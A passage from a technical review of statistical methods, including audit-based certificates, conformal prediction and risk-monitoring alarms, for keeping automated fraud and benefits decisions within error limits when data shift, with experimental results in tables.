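The automation and review rates add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions. On IEEE-CIS, analysts decided 15.6% of transactions and audited approximately another 8.4%.

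On the first test day on IEEE-CIS, the framework had 6,643 audited outcomes, including 85 errors (1.3%). The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just within the limit. The model approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions, and analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308. Of the automatic approvals, 41 (1.5%) turned out to be fraud. The evidence was 15 days old on average, so the threshold would have failed if the team had allowed for the error rate rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

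The average error rates were within their limits, but on Elliptic++ the observed rate exceeded its limit in about 20% of the combinations of time step and automatic action. The certificate allows this, as it allows the benefits office to exceed its limit in an occasional month. It also limits the number of errors but not their monetary value. On ULB-Worldline, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was about three times its share of the payments.

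Results also depended on which transactions happened to be selected for audit. On ULB-Worldline, the automation rate ranged from about 33% to 96% across the ten selections. With a simpler model, the automation rate fell to 35.6% on IEEE-CIS, 52.7% on ULB-Worldline and 36.4% on Elliptic++.

A comparison method that used the same audits without an allowance needed less human review on all three datasets, by 0.9, 7.2 and 1.7 points. The allowance was zero in this comparison, so the difference must come from something else, such as how each method computes its bounds. Deng instead attributes it to accounting for the age of the evidence.

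Automation fell quickly as the allowed rise in risk per time period grew. The first column gives this allowance as a share of the limit. For IEEE-CIS, 2.5% means 0.05 percentage points a day.

| Allowance per period, as a share of the limit | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
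| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the time periods differ. At 2.5%, the age of the evidence used up 37% of the risk limit on IEEE-CIS and 22% on Elliptic++.

### How much auditing is worth the work

More audits can justify automating more decisions, but people have to do the audits. On IEEE-CIS, with a three-day delay, a 10% audit rate required the least human work. The audit rates determine how the total work is divided in this table.

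| Audit rate | Total human review | Decided by analysts | Audits of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut analysts' ordinary decisions by 8.5 points but added 4.7 points of audits. Raising it from 10% to 20% cut ordinary decisions by only another 2.8 points and added 9.1 points of audits. The best rate depends on the data. Without a delay, analysts had the least work at a 20% audit rate on both ULB-Worldline and Elliptic++.

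When audit results arrive late, fewer outcomes are usable, and those outcomes are older. On ULB-Worldline, with a 10% audit rate, a certificate was available 25% of the time without a delay, 12% with a three-hour delay and 3% with a seven-hour delay. On Elliptic++, a delay of seven time steps cut automation from 75% to 42%. Ao and colleagues find that late audit results postpone a decision by at most the longest delay and don't raise its cost. But they assume that cases keep coming from the same distribution, so the evidence doesn't become outdated.

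At a 10% audit rate, staff at the benefits office would review about 2,395 applications a month instead of 1,550. The office has enough staff to review 3,000, but the workload can peak above the average. On ULB-Worldline, people reviewed 35% of transactions in a typical hour but had to review all of them in the busiest hours.

### The allowance remains a judgement

Deng ran a fourth test on BAF, a set of synthetic applications to open accounts, and stated in advance that automation would stop completely at an allowance of 10% of the limit per month. Instead it stayed at 99.2%, and all ten runs missed the endpoint. This was not a safety failure, because only 1.3% of the test applications were fraudulent, so approving nearly all of them met the 2% limit even after deducting the allowance. The result shows that a fixed percentage can't serve as a general signal to stop automating.

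Past audits couldn't be used to set the allowance either. When Deng used them to bound how much risk had risen from one period to the next, the typical bound was 8 to 16 times the risk limit. With a 2% limit, that would mean allowing for a rise of at least 16 percentage points per period. The actual rise may have been smaller, but there were too few audits to rule out one that large.

In another simulation, the current risk was 5% above the limit, so any certificate was false. The true rise in risk since the audits was a quarter or half of the limit. The next table shows the highest rate of false certificates for each allowance.

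| Allowance used, relative to the true rise | Highest rate of false certificates |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| Half | 60.59% |
| Correct | 4.06% |
| One and a half times | 0.045% |

More audits don't protect an office that leaves out the allowance, because they only provide stronger evidence that the risk was low in the past. In cases where automation was safe, using an allowance 50% larger than the correct one reduced the average chance of a certificate from 29.5% to 1.2%.

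The experiments are therefore good evidence about the trade-off between audits, delay and automation, but not about what allowance a real office should choose. The datasets also contain no real audits or analysts, so the results don't account for auditor error.

### Learning where the old model fails

Audits can also show which cases the model gets wrong. Audited Conformal Prediction, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2026, keeps the old model and uses a random sample of new cases with known outcomes. It trains a second model on half of the sample to predict whether the old model is right, and calibrates the prediction sets on the other half. Because the calibration cases come from the new distribution, the method guarantees average coverage without any assumption about the shift.

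One version adjusts the old model's probabilities. In a yes-or-no decision, if the old model's output is payment and the second model estimates a 70% chance that this is correct, the adjusted probabilities are 70% for payment and 30% for refusal. Another version groups cases by the second model's estimate and calibrates the groups so that each has at least 90% coverage.

The guarantee for the groups depends on how well the second model identifies unreliable cases. With a 90% target, coverage among the truly unreliable cases can fall short by up to

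1.1 × (share of all cases in the wrong group) / (share that are truly unreliable).

If 10% of cases are unreliable and the second model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, the guarantee drops from 90% to 68%.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with five possible outcomes. The old model was trained on 10,000 cases, and the outcome had become completely random in 10% of the new cases. All methods had average coverage of about 90%, but their coverage differed widely on the random cases.

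| Method | Coverage of random cases, 200 new outcomes | 1,000 new outcomes | 5,000 new outcomes | Average set size with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 45% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Retrained model | 81% | 68% | 73% | 2.4 |
| Adjusted probabilities | 67% | 84% | 87% | 1.8 |
| Reliability groups | 74% | 90% | 91% | 1.9 |

With 200 new outcomes, the retrained model covered the most random cases, but only because its sets contained an average of 3.8 of the five possible outcomes, even for easy cases. With 1,000 new outcomes, the version with reliability groups gave sets averaging 4.3 outcomes for the most random cases and 1.4 for the others. An office would refer nearly all of the most random cases and could still automate many of the rest.

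The second test used tumour images, with 10% of the new cases from a different hospital. On the images the old model was least likely to get right, its coverage was 18% with 200 new outcomes. Reliability groups raised this to 75%, with an average set size of 1.12. Retraining reached 86%, but its average set size was 1.39, which would mean many more referrals. With 2,000 new outcomes, coverage was 88% for reliability groups and 91% for retraining.

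The method needs enough errors to learn from, but half of the benefits office's 845 monthly audits would contain only about seven wrong decisions. It guarantees coverage but not selective risk, so the office would still need a separate certificate for its automated decisions.

### How many new outcomes separate thresholds need

An office may want 90% coverage for each correct outcome separately, so that the same guarantee applies to cases that should be refused and cases that should be paid. In their July 2026 analysis, Han and colleagues calculate how many new cases this requires when nothing links the old outcomes to the new ones.

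Suppose the office has m new cases that deserve refusal and uses their highest score as the threshold. The threshold is too low if all m scores fall below the level needed for 90% coverage, which happens with probability 0.9^m. To guarantee coverage for K possible outcomes at once, the method requires this probability to be at most delta/(2K). If an outcome has too few cases to meet this limit, the method includes it in every prediction set.

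| Possible outcomes | Delta | New cases needed per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (benefits office) | 10% | 39 |
| 60 | 5% | 74 |
| 345 | 5% | 91 |

These are the smallest numbers that allow any usable threshold, and the resulting sets can be large. In a test with 60 types of human action and 79 new cases per type, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate thresholds. The ratio fell to 2.9 with 99 cases per type and 2.25 with 149. The ordinary thresholds used the same new cases but had no guarantee that held for every type at once.

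Thresholds based on a few new cases can give worse coverage than thresholds based on many old ones. In the same test, ordinary thresholds based on 19 new cases per type gave 76% coverage in the weakest tenth of types, compared with 79% for thresholds based on old data. The new data did better only once there were about 42 cases per type, or 2,520 in total.

Setting thresholds precisely takes many more cases. For a permitted threshold error of epsilon, the total number of cases needed grows in proportion to K × log(K) / epsilon², so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Han and colleagues prove that no method with a fixed number of cases per outcome can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, even with unlimited old data and unlimited new files without outcomes.

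Rare outcomes require a larger audit sample because the office can't tell in advance which applications should have them. If 10% of applications should be refused, the office needs to sample about 390 at random to find 39 of them. If 2% should get a reduced payment, it needs about 1,950 to find 39. In a simulation with 345 outcomes, where the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a random sample averaging 91 cases per outcome still left 59% of outcomes without a usable threshold.

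## Adjusting thresholds and raising alarms while cases arrive

An office that learns correct outcomes one at a time can use each one immediately to adjust its threshold or decide whether to keep relying on it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to adjust the threshold so that average coverage stays on target however the cases change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

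The method keeps a working error level, which starts at alpha and determines the threshold for the next prediction set. After each case, the office updates it:

new level = old level + gamma × (alpha − miss).

Here, miss is 1 if the set omitted the correct outcome and 0 otherwise, and gamma is a step size the office chooses. With an alpha of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each set that contains the correct outcome raises the level by 0.001. The decreases and increases cancel out when one set in ten misses.

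The long-run bound takes two steps to derive.

1. If the level falls below 0, the next set contains every outcome. It can't miss, so the level rises. If the level goes above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. A single step is always smaller than gamma, so the level stays between −gamma and 1 + gamma.
2. Over T cases, the level changes by gamma times the sum of (alpha − miss). The difference between the miss rate and alpha is therefore the size of that change divided by gamma × T.

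The level starts at 0.1 and can move by at most 0.91, to 1.01. The miss rate over T cases therefore differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), or 91/T. After 9,100 cases, less than a month's applications at the benefits office, the miss rate is within one percentage point of 10%.

The bound is tighter for too many misses than for too few. The level can fall at most 0.11 below its starting value, so the number of misses since the start can never exceed 10% of the cases by more than 11. The bound is weaker for a later stretch of cases, which could begin with the level at 1.01 and then contain up to 102 excess misses.

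A larger gamma makes the method react faster, but the sets swing more between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, which gives a bound of 181/T. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target and measured coverage over two-year windows. A fixed error level clearly failed on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, and on those four its coverage varied no more than it would by chance alone.

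### Good coverage with every automated decision wrong

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. Very large prediction sets can make up for a stretch of low coverage, but they don't help the office automate anything.

In an extreme example, the model becomes confidently wrong on every application, so a set contains the correct outcome only if it contains every possible outcome. After 12 misses, the level is below zero and the sets contain every outcome. Eight applications later, the level is back at zero. The office then builds an ordinary set with one outcome, which misses, and it takes nine more full sets to bring the level back to zero. This cycle repeats, so coverage is 90%, the target. But every automated decision is wrong, because the office automates only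 the applications with ordinary sets and refers the rest.

The method also needs the correct outcome of every case soon after the prediction. Stock prices provide an outcome every day, but the office learns nothing about an automated decision unless someone audits it. Using only the referred cases would cause the selective labels problem. The office could instead update the level using a random 10% of all applications. At 1,000 outcomes a month, it would reach 9,100 in about nine months.

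### Learning from partial feedback

Newer methods work with fewer outcomes. They pick a threshold at random from a list and gradually give more weight to thresholds that have done well. Their guarantees depend on regret, the method's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, assume that a user marks each answer as right or wrong. The system is never given the correct answer, and it gets no information about the model's accuracy when it abstains. But it can use one mark to evaluate many thresholds, because if the model answered and was wrong, every threshold that would have let it answer would have led to the same error. Their method, ExAUL, uses this to learn almost as fast as a method that is given every outcome.

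Unlike adaptive conformal inference, ExAUL limits selective risk. The proof compares ExAUL with a threshold that always abstains and so makes no errors. A method with low regret against that threshold can't have made many more errors than the limit allows. The guarantee holds with high probability, even if someone chooses each question in response to the system's earlier behaviour. However, the margin above the limit shrinks slowly. With 1,000 thresholds, a delta of 10% and the benefits office's usual automation rate, the margin would take about 2.2 million applications, or 18 years' worth, to fall to one percentage point.

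In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% limit, GPT-5.4 had a selective risk of about 11% with ExAUL, compared with 19% when it answered everything. In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of questions. When 80% of the questions came from the harder set, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 13.8%, still above the limit after 60,000 questions. Across all the mixes, the risk was 16–21% on the harder set and 5–7% on the easier one, a large difference that the average again did not show. Another language model marked the answers in that test and agreed with people on only 92% of a sample of responses.

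An office can't count on applicants to provide such marks, since few people will report that they received too much money.

In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, Yang, Kim and Park (2026) study systems that learn the correct outcome only when the prediction set contains it. For example, a clerk might pick the right code from a shortlist but record nothing when the code isn't there. Their guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, whereas earlier guarantees for this setting required independent cases from one distribution. They report set sizes comparable to those of a method that sees every outcome.

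The method's published bound doesn't limit the excess miss rate, because one of its terms equals that rate. Comparing the method with the threshold that includes every outcome gives a bound that works. With a 10% target, the loss is at least 0.72 higher for a miss than for a hit, apart from a term that vanishes over time, so the miss rate is at most about the regret per case divided by 0.72. But this bound goes to zero, which means that in the long run the method misses almost no outcomes rather than 10% of them. An office using it would get larger sets than it needs and refer more cases.

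*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to an office without audits. For each case, the system either produces a prediction set or gets the correct outcome from a person, but never both, so no one checks the automated decisions. Cases go to a person with a fixed probability, whatever the model's confidence, so the outcomes collected are representative for the same reason that random audits are.

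The guarantee is that expected coverage is at least a chosen level minus

(2 × √ln(number of thresholds) + 1) / T^(1/3).

The system would issue queries for about 2% of the office's 120,000 applications a year, or about 200 a month. With 32 thresholds, guaranteeing 90% coverage would require choosing a level of 99.6%. The proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their behaviour in response to earlier decisions.

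Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts messages to a chatbot into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary messages to 59% on messages rewritten to evade it. The method used outcomes for about 5% of the messages and needed somewhat larger sets to reach the same coverage as adaptive conformal inference, which used every outcome. On the rewritten messages, even a good configuration produced sets averaging three of the 14 categories, with 72% coverage. An office could automate few decisions with sets of that size.

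The next table compares the guarantees for a year's applications.

| Method | When the system gets feedback | What it limits | Possible shortfall after 120,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | After every case | Average miss rate | 0.01 points |
| ExAUL | After every automated answer, right or wrong only | Selective risk | 4.3 points |
| Yang and colleagues | When the set contains the outcome | Average miss rate | Depends on the regret |
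| Skalse and colleagues | For random cases that the model doesn't decide | Expected coverage | 9.6 points |

### An alarm that the office can check at any time

An office may prefer to keep its threshold and find out when the certificate no longer holds. If it tests its audits monthly, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year could reach 72%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with a betting process. The earlier betting bounds used a gambler who profits from correct decisions. Here, the gambler bets that the risk is above the limit, and so profits from errors. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which each audited decision multiplies by

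1 + stake × (loss − limit).

The stake can depend only on earlier cases. As with the earlier bounds, if the risk stays within the limit, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. So the office can check the wealth after every audit and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 10, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. But the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the risk is within the limit.

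If the office has a 2% limit and uses a stake of 1.84, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.963. If the legal amendment raises selective risk to 5.6%, the alarm goes off after about 100 audits. At 845 audits a month, this takes four days plus the wait for results. The change in the mix of applications raised selective risk only to 2.67%, and detecting that would take about 2,200 audits, or three months, even with the best stake.

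Those figures assume that monitoring starts when the change happens. If the office had already used the stake of 1.84 during a normal month, the gambler would have lost almost everything, and the alarm for the amendment would take about 800 audits instead of 100. Timans and colleagues' delay bound also grows with the time before the shift. Their formula reduces the problem by setting the stake to zero while the average loss so far is within the limit. They also use only recent cases to set the stake, which speeds up detection but, they warn, can make false alarms more likely.

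The tests used pictures with a growing share of unfamiliar objects, five years of satellite images, and data from a ship's turbine that was wearing out. The limits on risk and on false alarms (delta) were both 10%. An alarm based on the average loss so far too often went off before the risk exceeded its limit. The betting methods kept false alarms within delta but detected violations later. On the satellite images, the process described here had the shortest detection delays among the methods that controlled false alarms.

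This kind of monitoring requires knowing the correct outcomes. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement by using the model's outputs to estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. They then test whether estimated accuracy is lower on new cases than on old ones by more than a set margin. On satellite images, the test detected every drop in accuracy of more than three percentage points. But the estimates must be accurate on the new cases, which Pouget and colleagues note is impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift. Like other checks of files and scores, the test would miss the legal amendment.

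### A calibration set that keeps growing

Audits can also enlarge the calibration set, so the office may want to recalculate its threshold as new audit results arrive. But an ordinary certificate covers only one calculation. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* proves that, under mild conditions, the true risk will exceed the limit infinitely often if the office keeps recalculating indefinitely.

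The paper's method uses a larger safety margin so that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the risk stays within the limit after every recalculation. For a 2% limit on marginal risk and a delta of 10%, it needs at least 285 calibration cases to certify anything. With 999 cases, it allows 5 errors, while the exact binomial bound for a single calculation allows 13. With ten times as many cases, it allows 148 errors, and the binomial bound allows about 180. The paper proves that no margin that shrinks faster can give the same guarantee.

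This guarantee allows the office to recalculate the certificate repeatedly, but it requires all the cases to come from one distribution, or the office to know the density ratio. If the amendment took effect after two years of audits, outcomes from before the change would make up most of the calibration set for months, and the certificate would be false without any warning. The office could run the betting process on its latest audits to detect this.

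### What to do after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the office can't send every application to staff, because it receives 10,000 a month and they can handle only 3,000. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among several responses. It checks the correct outcomes of randomly chosen recent cases and computes an upper bound on their risk that stays valid under repeated checks. While the bound is within the limit, the system makes only adjustments that take few resources, such as recalibrating the model's probabilities. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to people and then restores an earlier model or retrains the current one.

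In one test, a model examined tissue images from a changing sequence of hospitals. The limit on risk was 20%, and correct outcomes arrived 50 steps late. Delay and recovery time are also measured in steps.

| Response | Violations | Detection delay | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain on doubtful cases | 14 | 24 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 3 | 18 | 74 | 58.0 |
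| Full system without the risk bound | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Full system | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

Detection delays were similar, so the full system did better because of how it responded after detection. On a harder sequence of pictures in different styles, it had one violation, compared with 63 for alarms alone.

The results don't show how many cases the system still decided or its selective risk on them, so some of the improvement may come from more referrals. The costs depend on assumed values of 0.3 units for referrals and 12 for retraining, and an office with few caseworkers might need a much higher value for referrals. The risk bound applies to a window of recent cases, which may include many from before a shift.

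Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report both the automation rate and the selective risk in *SHIFT-JEV*. Their system uses a language model to choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They certify one threshold on familiar data and another on two deliberately different datasets. After an alarm, the system uses the stricter threshold.

They simulated streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 shifted ones, with a 10% limit on selective risk. In the table, figures before the arrow are for a system with one fixed threshold, and figures after it are for SHIFT-JEV. All figures cover only the shifted cases, and the last column gives the share of streams whose selective risk exceeded the limit.

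| Shift, size of model | Automation rate | Selective risk | Streams over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, small | 18.2% → 9.2% | 27.3% → 9.9% | 98% → 44% |
| Exam questions, large | 66.5% → 59.3% | 16.0% → 12.5% | 100% → 84% |
| Different frequencies of news topics, large | 93.5% → 86.3% | 8.6% → 5.5% | 20% → 0% |
| Extra, nearly identical option, small | 53.4% → 38.1% | 6.5% → 2.5% | 10% → 0% |
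| Many requests that fit no listed option, small | 14.0% → 4.6% | 7.2% → 8.6% | 20% → 38% |

SHIFT-JEV usually lowered both figures, but on the exam questions the larger model still exceeded the limit in most streams. Its errors came with high confidence, so a stricter threshold removed only some of them. In the last row, the system automated about a third as many cases and had a higher error rate on them. The two systems used different scores, so the switch after an alarm may not explain all of the change.

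The alarms worked well for some shifts. A test on the distance between new and old inputs detected 97–98% of full changes of subject, within 12 cases on average, but it almost never detected changes in how often each option was correct. A test that counted how often the model proposed each option detected 95% of those changes with the small model and 99% with the large one, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, above the 5% that Saeed and colleagues aimed for. The changes in frequency didn't reduce accuracy, so an alarm didn't mean that the model had become worse, which is also true of other input detectors.

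Some failures occurred even though the inputs had not changed. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, every answer was wrong, but SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60% of the cases.

They also retrained the models on new kinds of cases and certified a new threshold for each kind, using 160 cases with known outcomes. On requests that often fit no listed option, the larger model automated 67% of cases at the new threshold, with a selective risk of 3.5%. On financial news, it answered only 7.3% of cases and got 27% of those wrong (about 6 of 22). That error rate is far above the 10% limit, though 22 answers are too few for a precise estimate.
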